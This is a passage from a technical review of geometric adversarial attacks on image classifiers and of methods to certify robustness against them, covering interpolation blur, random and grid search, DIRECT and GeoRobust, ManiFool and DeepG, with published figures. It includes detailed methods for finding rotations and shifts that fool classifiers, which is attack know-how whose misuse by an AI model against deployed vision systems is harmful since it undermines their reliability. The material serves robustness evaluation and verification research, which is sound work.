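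The method places the random points on the output grid and then transforms them. If the transformation shrinks the image, the points spread over a larger part of the original. If it enlarges the image, the points could all land in the same pixel, so the method scatters them again.

Jiang and colleagues tested alignment 80 times by applying a random rotation, shift and change of scale to a picture, then using gradients to search for the matching transformation. The rotations had a standard deviation of 45° and the shifts one of a tenth of the picture's width, so many of them were larger than the spatial attacks allow. The fitted slopes gave clearly better alignment than bilinear ones, even at full resolution, and the difference was largest on natural photographs. When the output had an eighth of the original resolution, the bilinear search essentially failed.

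Plots of the gradient at different positions suggest why. With fitted slopes, the arrows pointed towards the correct position from farther away, so the search succeeds from a wider range of starting points, called the basin of convergence. Spreading the random points over a larger area widens the basin further but blurs the picture and makes the final alignment less exact. The method is also slower than bilinear sampling, running at 67 per cent of its speed in the forward pass and 40 per cent in the backward pass.

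Jiang and colleagues then trained networks that reposition a traffic sign before classifying it. At full resolution, changing the sampling method lowered the error rate from 6.29 to 6.08 per cent with one design and from 5.68 to 4.85 per cent with another. At an eighth of the resolution, the first design improved much more, from 15.31 to 10.89 per cent. On MNIST, both sampling methods had an error rate of 1.4 per cent. Spatial attacks keep the image at full resolution, so the smaller gains measured there are more relevant.

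These experiments cover alignment and training, not attacks. An attacker could avoid the extra blur by giving the network an ordinary bilinear image and using the fitted slopes only to choose the next step. This should help the search get past ripples about a pixel wide, but it would change only the brightness slope. The gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel would still describe the loss only near the current image, so the search could still stop at a peak created by the network itself.

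### Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic sampling

Bilinear interpolation is one of several ways to fill in a pixel. Nearest-neighbour sampling, which Jaderberg and colleagues mention as an alternative, copies the closest pixel. Bicubic interpolation takes a weighted average of 16 pixels, some with negative weights. Sinc interpolation, the ideal method in signal-processing theory, uses every pixel and preserves all the detail the grid can hold. The table shows calculated effects of a horizontal shift, using a common version of the bicubic weights.

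| Method | Brightest pixel after a half-pixel shift (originally 100) | Contrast of 4-pixel stripes after a half-pixel shift | Slope of brightness with respect to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 100 | 100% | Zero, with sudden jumps in brightness |
| Bilinear | 50 | 71% | Constant within a pixel, jumps between pixels |
| Bicubic | 56 | 88% | Changes continuously |
| Ideal (sinc) | 64 | 100% | Changes smoothly |

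Nearest-neighbour sampling avoids blur but leaves spatial PGD with no gradient. It also produces only a finite number of different pictures, so one could in principle check them all. Bicubic interpolation removes the jumps in slope and restores more than half of the contrast lost in the stripes. It would probably make the gradient somewhat more reliable, but the brightest pixel still dims almost as much as with bilinear interpolation.

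Even ideal interpolation lowers the brightest pixel to 64, because the true peak now lies between two pixels. The detail is still there, since the other pixels change so that the sum of squares stays the same. But a network that takes the largest value, as max-pooling does, would still respond differently to a half-pixel shift. Some ripples therefore come from how the network processes a sampled picture, and better interpolation cannot remove them.

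Rotation creates a further problem. A square grid can hold detail √2 times finer along its diagonals than along its rows and columns. When a rotation turns fine diagonal detail towards the rows, the new grid can't represent it, which causes aliasing. Aganj and colleagues calculate the share of the picture's range of frequencies that this affects at an angle θ between 0° and 90°:

A(θ) = (1/cos θ − 1)(1/sin θ − 1).

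The share is about 7 per cent at 10° and 15 per cent at 30°, even with ideal interpolation. It matters more in pictures with more fine diagonal detail. Repeated transformations add to the damage because each one interpolates an already altered picture. This accumulation complicates some proofs based on randomized smoothing.

### How much of the measured fragility is blur?

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues' grid tests shifts of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. Bilinear interpolation blurs the image most at half-pixel shifts, such as −1.5 and 1.5. Of the 25 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift, 12 have a half-pixel shift in one direction and four have one in both. In those four, every new pixel is the plain average of four old ones. Some of the failures the grid finds may therefore come from the blur rather than the movement.

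On ImageNet, the five shift values are whole pixels (−24, −12, 0, 12 and 24), so shifting without rotating causes no blur. Yet the grid of shifts alone lowered the standard network's accuracy by 15.5 points. On CIFAR-10, where most of the shift combinations blur the image, accuracy dropped by 26.5 points. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the extra 11 points to blur.

Standard CIFAR-10 training includes random cropping, which moves the picture by whole pixels without interpolating. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a network without cropping, and the grid of shifts lowered its accuracy from 90.34 to 46.07 per cent, a drop of 44.3 points. Cropping removed about 18 points of that drop. It never showed the network a blurred picture, so those 18 points probably came from the change of position.

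Other results suggest that blur does matter. The ImageNet network trained on random rotations and shifts correctly labelled 65.96 per cent of the original pictures but 70.27 per cent of randomly shifted ones. Nearly all of its training pictures had been interpolated, so the sharp originals may have been less familiar to it. The originals also had no black edges, which could also explain the gap. But when Engstrom and colleagues gave every picture a black border and trained a new network, it was still about three points more accurate on randomly transformed pictures than on untransformed ones.

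Experiments with cyclic shifts separate the effects of movement and blur more clearly. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) reports tests of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet, and *Alias-Free ViT* reports the same kind of test for XCiT, a vision transformer. Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation, and both studies used ideal interpolation for half-pixel shifts, so blur does not affect the results.

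| Network | No shift | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst shift on a half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12% | 76.63% | 73.65% |
| XCiT, nano | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT, small | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

All three networks lost accuracy without any interpolation, and the smallest transformer lost almost 20 points. For ConvNeXt, the half-pixel grid contains all the whole-pixel shifts and about three times as many others, so some of the extra three points lost with half-pixel shifts may come from trying more shifts. The XCiT tests used equal numbers of half-pixel and whole-pixel shifts, but the half-pixel shifts had a range of only 3 pixels, compared with 6 for the whole-pixel shifts.

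Michaeli and colleagues also tried shifts of at most one pixel, in steps as fine as a twelfth of a pixel. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell to 77.82 per cent. A version with adaptive subsampling, whose predictions do not change under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, fell from 82.11 to 76.31 per cent. Small fractional shifts can therefore cause errors even when interpolation preserves all the detail.

They then switched to bilinear interpolation, with a black border and shifts of up to 8 pixels. Their alias-free network has no guarantee under these conditions, but on the largest grid it was over 4 points more accurate than either of the other two. All three networks received equally blurred images, so part of the accuracy loss under bilinear interpolation must come from how a network processes them.

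In *Alias-Free ViT*, the standard ViT was the most fragile of the tested models when shifts moved part of the picture out of view, but it did better than the ordinary XCiT, Swin and CvT models under bilinear shifts of up to one pixel. A network that is fragile under larger movements can therefore be relatively robust to interpolated shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

### Main cause or addition?

If blur caused most of the failures, spatial PGD should find them easily. Near 0°, the point of greatest blur is never more than half a pixel away in either direction, and the ripples would lead the search towards it. At larger angles the blur is about the same everywhere, so a random starting point would already have it. The failures that spatial PGD misses must mostly have another cause.

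Ripples could still keep the search from reaching those failures, but they are weakest for rotations, which on their own reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy far more than shifts did. Auto-PGD also did poorly in Theau and Ducoffe's tests on aircraft images, where the attacker could change only the roll angle, so there were no shifts to produce regular ripples. The attacks that displace every pixel separately use the same bilinear formula and succeed.

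Interpolation is therefore probably a secondary cause, after the small number of parameters and the network's uneven response to large movements. It probably disrupts the search most when the rotation is close to zero and the loss is otherwise flat, as on parts of the MNIST surfaces. Spatial PGD missed about as large a share of the breakable pictures on ImageNet as on MNIST, although a half-pixel blur removes much less of what matters in a picture 299 pixels wide. This is only weak evidence that interpolation is not the main cause, because the ImageNet loss may also change more slowly per pixel, in which case a fainter ripple from interpolation would be enough to stop the search.

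## Random sampling, grids and global optimisation

An attacker with only three numbers to choose can try many transformations and keep the worst, without using gradients. Random sampling will probably find any failure that covers a large enough share of the allowed range. A grid finds every failure that is wide compared with the grid's spacing, and global optimisation methods such as DIRECT often need far fewer evaluations. These searches cannot rule out failures between the points they have tried unless the evaluator knows how fast the classifier's scores can change, or the transformation can produce only a finite number of images.

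### Random draws

If a share p of the allowed transformations fools the classifier on a picture, one random draw misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss with probability

(1 − p)^k.

When p is 1 per cent, 459 draws have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance takes 44 draws when p is 10 per cent and 4,603 when p is 0.1 per cent. For small p, the number needed is about 4.6 divided by p.

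By the same formula, an evaluator who finds no failure in 459 draws can say with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the transformations fool the classifier on that picture. This may be enough when rotations and shifts occur by chance, but an attacker needs only one transformation that works.

The number of parameters affects p, although it doesn't appear in the formula. A region that spans a tenth of each parameter's range covers 10 per cent of the transformations with one parameter, 1 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, even 1 per cent corresponds to a block as large as 13° by 1.3 pixels in each shift direction. A block of 3° by 0.3 by 0.3 pixels covers only 0.0125 per cent, so it takes about 37,000 draws to have a 99 per cent chance of hitting it.

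### Uneven fragility

The standard CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues had 60.93 per cent accuracy under one random transformation. If every picture were equally likely to be mislabelled, the network would label 0.7 per cent of them (0.6093^10) correctly under all ten of ten random transformations. The measured worst-of-10 accuracy was 20.13 per cent. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1.0 per cent, but the measured accuracy was 47.83 per cent.

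The predictions fail because some pictures are much more fragile than others. Let q be the share of transformations under which a picture is classified correctly. Accuracy under one draw is the average of q over all pictures, while accuracy under ten draws is the average of q^10. If a third of the pictures have q = 0.95 and the rest have q = 0.44, one draw gives 61 per cent accuracy and ten draws give 20 per cent, close to the CIFAR-10 figures. Nearly all the pictures classified correctly under all ten draws come from the first group, and they are not robust, since each is misclassified under one transformation in twenty.

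This is why a few random draws can greatly overstate robustness even when they lower accuracy a lot. On MNIST, about 10 per cent of the correctly classified pictures failed at a fifth or more of the grid points. If random draws fail as often as grid points do, ten draws will include a failure at least 89 per cent of the time for such a picture, but only about 1 per cent of the time for a picture that fails at just one of the 775 points. Accuracy on that network was 73.32 per cent under worst-of-10 and 26.02 per cent under the grid, so most of the pictures that failed in the grid search must have failed at only a small share of its points.

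### The gap between grid points

How much a grid can miss depends on how quickly the classifier's output changes. Let the margin be the correct label's score minus the highest other score, so that the label is wrong when the margin is negative. Suppose the margin can change by at most Kθ per degree of rotation and by at most Ku and Kv per pixel of horizontal and vertical shift. These are Lipschitz constants. On a grid with spacings sθ, su and sv, no transformation is more than half a spacing from the nearest grid point in any parameter, so

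margin anywhere ≥ lowest margin on the grid − (Kθ·sθ + Ku·su + Kv·sv)/2.

The default CIFAR-10 grid has a spacing of 2° for rotation and 1.5 pixels for translation in each direction. If the constants were 0.5 per degree and 1 per pixel, the margin between grid points could be at most 2 lower than at the nearest grid point. A picture with a margin above 2 at all 775 points would then be provably robust, while one whose lowest margin on the grid is 1.5 might not be robust.

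A finer grid narrows this gap, but the cost grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose there are n parameters, the margin can change by at most K across the full range of each, and the grid has m equally spaced values per parameter, each in the middle of its own cell. The gap is then at most nK/(2m). To keep it below ε, the evaluator needs m = nK/(2ε) values per parameter and

(nK/(2ε))^n

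points in total. With K = 12 and ε = 1, that is 6 points for one parameter, 144 for two, 5,832 for three and 331,776 for four. Halving ε doubles the number of points with one parameter and multiplies it by eight with three.

The same constants can be used to estimate how many random draws are needed to find a failure. If the worst margin is −2 and K is 12 for each of three parameters, the label is also wrong at every transformation that differs from the worst one by less than about 5.6 per cent of the range in each parameter. Unless this block extends past the edge of the allowed range, it covers 0.14 per cent of the transformations, and about 3,400 draws have a 99 per cent chance of hitting it. Failures with margins barely below zero can cover a much smaller region, so both methods can miss them.

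Random draws can find failures more reliably than a grid with the same number of points. The default grid is fine in angle but coarse in shift. If a failing block of 3° by 0.3 by 0.3 pixels is placed at random, the grid has a point inside it only about 2.5 per cent of the time, while 775 random draws would hit it 9 per cent of the time. But the grid covers the edges better, because 16 of its 25 combinations of shifts have the maximum shift in at least one direction, which random draws almost never have. If larger shifts cause more failures, the grid will find more of them than its number of points suggests.

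### When there are finitely many pictures

Trying every picture the transformation can produce avoids the gap. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) do this in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* with a tool called VeriVis. It relies on nearest-neighbour sampling, which rounds every position to a whole pixel, so most tiny changes in the angle leave the picture unchanged.

As the picture rotates, a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre moves up or down and rounds to a new row at about 0.29°, 0.86° and 1.43°, but nowhere else up to 2°. A pixel 10 places to the right doesn't change row until 2.9°. VeriVis calculates these critical angles for all the pixels and sorts them into one list. The picture can't change between two neighbouring angles on the list, so one test covers the whole interval. If the label is right in every test, it is right at every angle in the range. This works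 for any network design, because VeriVis only needs the network's outputs.

For rotations of up to 2° in either direction, Pei and colleagues list at most 8,370 critical angles for a square picture 100 pixels wide, 95,496 for one 224 pixels wide and 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide. These counts grow roughly with the cube of the width. Testing one picture on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, took 714.5 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. A range of 30° in either direction would have about 15 times as many critical angles and take about three hours. The method is more practical for CIFAR-10, where the 30° range should produce only about 4,000 different pictures.

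In tests on ten pictures for each of six ImageNet networks, roughly 5 to 27 per cent of the listed angles changed the label on average, even though no rotation exceeded 2°. Pei and colleagues also report that, for changes in brightness rather than rotation, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search. This ratio exaggerates the weakness of gradient attacks because it counts every failing value, whereas an attack needs to find only one failure per picture to lower attacked accuracy.

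For combined transformations, VeriVis tests every combination of the critical values. This covers rotations and shifts if the software rounds positions after each step. If the software rotates and shifts in a single step, fractional shifts also affect the rounding, so there are many more possible images than VeriVis tests. The guarantee also doesn't cover the bilinear interpolation that Engstrom and colleagues use, because pixel values then change continuously with the angle.

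### How DIRECT divides the range

An evaluator who knows a Lipschitz constant can skip much of the range. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at some angle and can rise by at most 0.05 per degree. Within 5° of that angle, it can't exceed 0.35. If the search has already found a loss of 0.6 elsewhere, it can ignore this interval. The review *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) points out that this requires knowing the constant accurately. The search may skip the worst case if the assumed value is too low, and it skips very little if the value is too high.

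Jones and colleagues published DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", in 1993 for cases where the constant is unknown. It first evaluates the loss at the centre of the box of allowed rotations and shifts, which is the original picture. Along the direction of each side, it evaluates two more points, one on either side of the centre and a third of the side's length away. It then cuts the box into thirds along each side in turn, so that every evaluated point is at the centre of its own smaller box. It starts with the side along which it found the highest loss, which leaves that point in one of the largest new boxes. In later rounds, it cuts only the longest sides of each box.

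Next, DIRECT decides which boxes to cut further. For a box with loss L(c) at its centre and half-width σ, a Lipschitz constant K would limit the loss inside to

L(c) + K·σ.

DIRECT cuts a box if, for some positive K, this limit is higher than that of every other box and exceeds the best loss so far by a small tolerance. Such boxes are called potentially optimal. A small K favours boxes where the loss is already high, while a large K favours large boxes that the search has hardly explored. One of the largest boxes always qualifies, because a large enough K outweighs any difference in loss. Every box is therefore cut eventually, and if the loss is continuous, the search gets as close to the true maximum as desired.

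If the narrow, high peak in the invented loss curve moves from 21° to 11° and the broad, low peak stays at −10°, the label is wrong between about 7.5° and 14.5°. DIRECT first evaluates 0°, −20° and 20°, where the loss is at most 0.13. It then cuts the middle box and finds losses of 0.47 at −6.7° and 0.40 at 6.7°. In the next round, it cuts the boxes around −6.7° and −20° and finds a loss of 0.58 at −8.9°, close to the low peak. A gradient search would stay near there. But the box from 10° to 30° is now the largest, so DIRECT must cut it in the following round, and it finds a loss of 1.41 at 13.3°, where the label is wrong.

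By the end of that round, DIRECT has made 15 evaluations. A plain grid of 15 angles would also have found this failure, so DIRECT has no real advantage here. It can save many more evaluations when there are several parameters and a full grid needs a large number of points.

### GeoRobust on ImageNet

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted DIRECT to image classifiers. Its tool, GeoRobust, looks for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that gives the lowest margin. A graphics processor can evaluate a batch of pictures in little more time than a single one, so GeoRobust cuts more boxes per round than DIRECT does. It stops cutting a box when the box's sides reach a minimum length. In the ImageNet tests, this was 1/729 of each range, or about 0.05° for rotations of up to 20° in either direction.

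Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where n is the number of parameters and K is the Lipschitz constant after scaling each parameter's range to length 1. With four parameters and 150 rounds, the maximum in the ImageNet tests, this is about 0.29K. If K is 20, the guaranteed error is 5.7, which is too large to say much about a typical picture. Halving it would take 16 times as many rounds. In the worst case, GeoRobust has the same exponential cost as a grid, so its advantage has to come from how it performs in practice.

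Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 74 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures. They allowed rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to a tenth of the picture's width and scale changes of up to 10 per cent. The table gives the resulting accuracy, with the number of evaluations per picture in brackets.

| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random draws | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
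| Rotation and shift | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| Rotation, shift and scale | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

With all three transformations combined, GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image and the grid took 251 seconds. Random sampling came within three points of the grid's result with less than a tenth of the evaluations, so it remains a good first test even with four parameters.

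The columns measure slightly different things. With random draws or the grid, a picture counts as robust if the search finds no failure. Wang and colleagues count a picture as verified only if GeoRobust's estimate of the lowest possible margin is above zero. GeoRobust's 46 per cent for rotation and shift may therefore be lower than the grid's 49 per cent because it found more failures, or because its estimate was cautious.

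Their benchmark of 18 ImageNet classifiers gives the two measures separately, again with all three transformations. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | No attack | Attacked accuracy | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
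| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT, large | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The last four are vision transformers, so rotations, shifts and changes of scale can fool these newer designs too. The benchmark doesn't include a gradient search, so we can't tell whether spatial PGD would have found the same failures. Training against pixel changes hardly helped. It raised Inception-v3's accuracy under attack from 28.2 to 30.6 per cent, and its accuracy without an attack from 73.6 to 75.0 per cent.

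Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust, but size is not the only factor. The two smaller ViT models each have about 87 million parameters, yet their accuracies under attack differ by 18 points. ResNet-101 has about half as many parameters and is more robust than either.

### Why GeoRobust's lower bound is an estimate

Attacked accuracy in the benchmark is a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy. The estimated figure looks like a lower bound, and Wang and colleagues call it "verified", but it is not a sound certificate. GeoRobust calculates the lowest possible margin as

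lowest margin found − (largest slope observed so far) × (half the size of the box where it was found).

The observed slope is the difference in margin between two evaluated points, divided by the distance between them. It can't exceed the true Lipschitz constant but may be far below it, because the margin can change steeply and change back between the two points. The formula also covers only the box with the lowest margin so far, while the true minimum may be in another box. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, stating that the bound holds if GeoRobust has located a box that contains the global minimum.

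The invented curve shows how this can go wrong. After nine evaluations, the highest loss DIRECT has found is 0.58, at −8.9°, in a box that extends 1.1° to either side. The largest slope between evaluated points is 0.07 per degree, so the estimate of the highest possible loss is 0.58 + 0.07 × 1.1, or 0.66. A wrong label requires a loss above 0.69, so the picture would count as verified. But the loss reaches 2.5 at 11°, and the steepest slope on the curve is about 0.69 per degree, ten times the largest observed.

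GeoRobust normally makes hundreds of evaluations, so an error this crude is unlikely with one parameter. On CIFAR-10, its verified accuracy was 74.8 per cent for rotations of up to 10° and 66.4 per cent for rotations of up to 30°. A grid of 2,000 angles gave the same figures, while GeoRobust averaged only 244 evaluations per picture. But this agreement shows only that both searches found failures on the same number of pictures, or close to it. With four parameters, about 1,300 evaluations leave much larger gaps, and nobody has checked the four-parameter estimates against a sound bound.

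The result would be sound if the evaluator replaced the observed slope with a true Lipschitz constant and applied the limit to every box. However, the constant is hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues prove that bilinear rotation, shifting and scaling have bounded slopes, but they also note that calculating a network's smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. DIRECT doesn't supply a constant because it considers all possible values of the constant at once. According to *Global search based on efficient diagonal partitions* (2011), this also makes it difficult to stop DIRECT at a desired accuracy. In practice, the evaluator stops it when the budget runs out.

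### Combining gradients with sampling

Gradient ascent from several random starts is the simplest hybrid. Suppose one gradient search succeeds with probability q and takes as much computation as c random draws, each of which succeeds with probability p. At least one of those draws would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^c, so the gradient search is worthwhile only if q is higher than that. Ten gradient steps take about as much computation as 20 draws, counting forward and backward passes equally. If 1 per cent of transformations fool the model, the gradient search has to succeed from more than 18 per cent of its starting points.

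On the original version of the invented curve, a gradient search succeeds from a third of the starting points and twenty random draws have a 92 per cent chance of success, so the random draws are the better choice. Gradients help more when a failure is narrow but the slope leads towards it from far away. An attacker can also run DIRECT or random draws first, then start short gradient searches from the few worst points.

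Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, use gradients in a different way. Their algorithm, ManiFool, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label, instead of the worst one within a fixed range. At each step, it calculates the slope of the margin f with respect to every pixel. It also calculates a matrix J whose columns describe how the picture changes when each transformation parameter increases slightly. The direction of the next step is

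u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇f.

This is the combination of rotation and shift whose effect on the pixels best matches the pixel change that would lower the margin fastest. Unlike spatial PGD, it accounts for how strongly each parameter alters the picture. ManiFool chooses the length of each step by a line search and adds momentum, which keeps part of the previous step's direction. Kanbak and colleagues found that both make the search less likely to get stuck. They also run a separate search for each plausible wrong label and keep the smallest successful transformation.

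They compared ManiFool with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images, using a small convolutional network. Manitest searches a grid and is guaranteed to find the smallest transformation on that grid that fools the network. The distance in the table is the length of the path through pixel space from the original image to the transformed one, divided by the norm of the original.

| Transformations | Average distance, ManiFool | Average distance, Manitest | Time per picture, ManiFool | Time per picture, Manitest |
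|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shift | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scale and shift | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Rotation, scale and shift | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

With rotations and shifts, ManiFool's transformations were on average only about 5 per cent larger than Manitest's, which is surprisingly good for a gradient method given how badly spatial PGD does on the same kind of picture. This partly answers Engstrom and colleagues' doubt about how close ManiFool comes to an exhaustive search. But ManiFool had an easier task, since it could run one search per label and keep transforming the picture until the label changed. The average can also hide pictures on which ManiFool did badly, and the comparison doesn't cover CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

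Other methods use only the classifier's outputs. With three parameters, an attacker can estimate the gradient from six evaluations by moving each parameter slightly up and down. Computing the gradient exactly takes two passes, so access to the network's weights saves little computation. Following an estimated gradient leads to the same low local maxima as following the exact one, although moving the parameters further when estimating it can average out fluctuations about a pixel wide.

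Evolutionary methods such as CMA-ES draw a batch of transformations from a bell-shaped distribution, then move and reshape the distribution towards the most damaging ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries a transformation whose predicted loss is high or very uncertain. Fitting this model is worthwhile mainly when each evaluation is slow or expensive, as with a paid online service. With either method, a fixed number of evaluations does not prove that a picture is robust.

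Few recent studies compare these methods for attacks on image classifiers. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) compares CMA-ES with random search and three ways of estimating gradients, giving every method the same number of evaluations and each alternative to CMA-ES three random restarts. The search is over three rotation parameters of three-dimensional point clouds. But it looks for the rotation at which the model is most confident, so the results are at best indirect evidence about the worst case. In the closest recent test of an attack, Theau and Ducoffe found GeoRobust stronger than both random search and Auto-PGD on aircraft images.

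## Proofs that bound every transformed image

To prove that a classifier is robust to rotation, a verifier must cover infinitely many rotated versions of each image. It usually encloses them all in a simpler set, described by a few inequalities for each pixel, and tries to prove that the network labels everything in the set correctly. For small networks and a single transformation parameter, these proofs now take a few seconds or less per image, and the share of images proven robust can nearly match the accuracy under attack. The proofs become loose or slow when the network is large or several parameters vary together.

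### From tested angles to every angle

A search can miss failures between the angles it tests. To rule them out, a proof needs a limit on how much the margin can change from one tested angle to the next. The margin's Lipschitz constant would provide this limit, but it is hard to compute for a network, so GeoRobust uses observed slopes and gives only an estimate.

A single pixel is much easier to analyse than a network because its brightness after a rotation follows a known formula, whose maximum slope can be calculated. Verifiers for geometric transformations therefore first find limits on each pixel's brightness that hold for every allowed transformation. They then pass these limits to a verifier designed for pixel changes, which tries to prove that the network labels every image within the limits correctly.

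The set of images within the bounds contains every transformed image, so a proof for the whole set is sound. But the set also contains images that no rotation or translation can produce. If the network misclassifies one of those, the proof fails even though the network may be robust to rotations and translations. Tighter bounds exclude more of these images, so the verifier can certify more inputs.

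### An independent interval for each pixel

The simplest limits are the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take. Take again a row of black pixels with one white pixel, this time with a value of 1. When the attacker shifts the row to the right by t, a number between 0 and 1, the two pixels that share the brightness have the values

a = 1 − t and b = t.

Suppose also that the classifier's margin is a + b − 0.5. Since a + b is always 1, the margin is 0.5 at every shift, and the classifier is robust. But the interval for each pixel runs from 0 to 1, which allows both pixels to be 0. The margin would then be −0.5, so the proof fails. No shift makes the white pixel disappear, but the intervals include that case because they bound each pixel separately, even though one brightens as the other dims.

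The verifier can split the range of shifts into k equal pieces and bound each one separately. The lower bound on a + b is then 1 − 1/k, and three pieces are enough for a proof. But the error adds up over many pixels. If the margin is the total brightness of 50 such pairs minus 49.5, it is still 0.5 at every shift, but the interval proof needs more than 100 pieces.

Limits that depend on t avoid the problem. If the verifier keeps the formulas a = 1 − t and b = t, it can substitute them into the margin and get 0.5 without any splitting. In a real picture, most pixel values follow curves as t changes, which straight lines can't match exactly but can enclose fairly closely.

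### How DeepG finds linear bounds

Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG in 2019. It first splits the allowed range of transformations into pieces. For each pixel and each piece, it then looks for two linear functions that enclose the pixel's value p(κ), where κ is the list of transformation parameters:

w₁·κ + b₁ ≤ p(κ) ≤ w₂·κ + b₂ for every κ in the piece.

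To find the lower function, DeepG samples some transformations and computes the pixel's value at each. It uses linear programming to find the function that stays at or below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. In one worked example, a picture of a digit rotates by between 0° and 45°, or 0 to 0.785 radians. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, one pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is

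1.07 − 0.90θ,

which touches the first and last of them.

This line is not yet a sound bound. At θ = 0 its height is 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1. DeepG therefore calculates how far the line rises above the true curve anywhere in the piece. Let f(θ) be the height of the line minus the pixel's value. In an interval with centre c and half-width r, where the slope of f is never steeper than L,

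f(θ) ≤ f(c) + L·r.

DeepG repeatedly splits the interval with the highest limit until that limit is within a tolerance ε of the largest value of f it has found. The procedure resembles DIRECT, except that L is a proven limit on the slope, which DeepG gets by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the pixel formula. In the example, the search returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG lowers the line by the sum of the two, and

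0.97 − 0.90θ

is a sound lower bound at every angle in the piece. It finds the upper bound in the same way.

The correction must be precise, but the first step needs few samples. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scale changes of up to 5 per cent, Balunović and colleagues certified 54.8 per cent of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5 per cent and increased the time to compute the bounds from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, they certified 98.2 per cent, but computing the bounds took 46.1 seconds.

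### From pixel bounds to a certificate

DeepG passes the bounds to DeepPoly, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer. Linear layers cause no difficulty. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y has the upper bound

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 3, this allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Such errors accumulate over the layers, so loose pixel bounds weaken the final result more in a deep network. After the last layer, DeepPoly computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label. If all these bounds are positive for every piece of the range, the image is certified.

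Balunović and colleagues tested 100 pictures from each of three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their networks had 9,618 units for the greyscale datasets and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. They trained each network on randomly transformed pictures and on pixel-norm adversarial examples generated by PGD. The percentages in the table are out of the pictures that the network labels correctly before any transformation.

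| Dataset and largest transformation | Broken by 100 random draws | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST, rotation 5°, scale 5%, contrast and brightness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scale 20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
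| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shear 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

In the third row, the random attack caused no misclassifications, but DeepG certified only about a third of the images. The rest may be robust, or the attack may have missed transformations that cause misclassification.

True robust accuracy is much less uncertain for the network in the fifth row. Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on this network and certified 65 of 100 pictures, of which the network labelled 74 correctly without a rotation. Dividing 65 by 74 gives the published 87.8 per cent, so both groups probably used the same pictures. If so, the random attack succeeded on 8 of the 74 (10.8 per cent), which leaves 66, and true robust accuracy on these 100 pictures is either 65 or 66 per cent.

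### Training networks that are easier to verify

How many images a verifier can certify depends heavily on how the network was trained. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tried to certify it for shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. The last column gives the share of images for which the attack found no misclassification and the verifier found no proof.

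| Training | Broken by random attack | Certified with DeepG | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| Random shifts | 4.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| PGD | 45.5% | 20.2% | 34.3% |
| PGD and random shifts | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |

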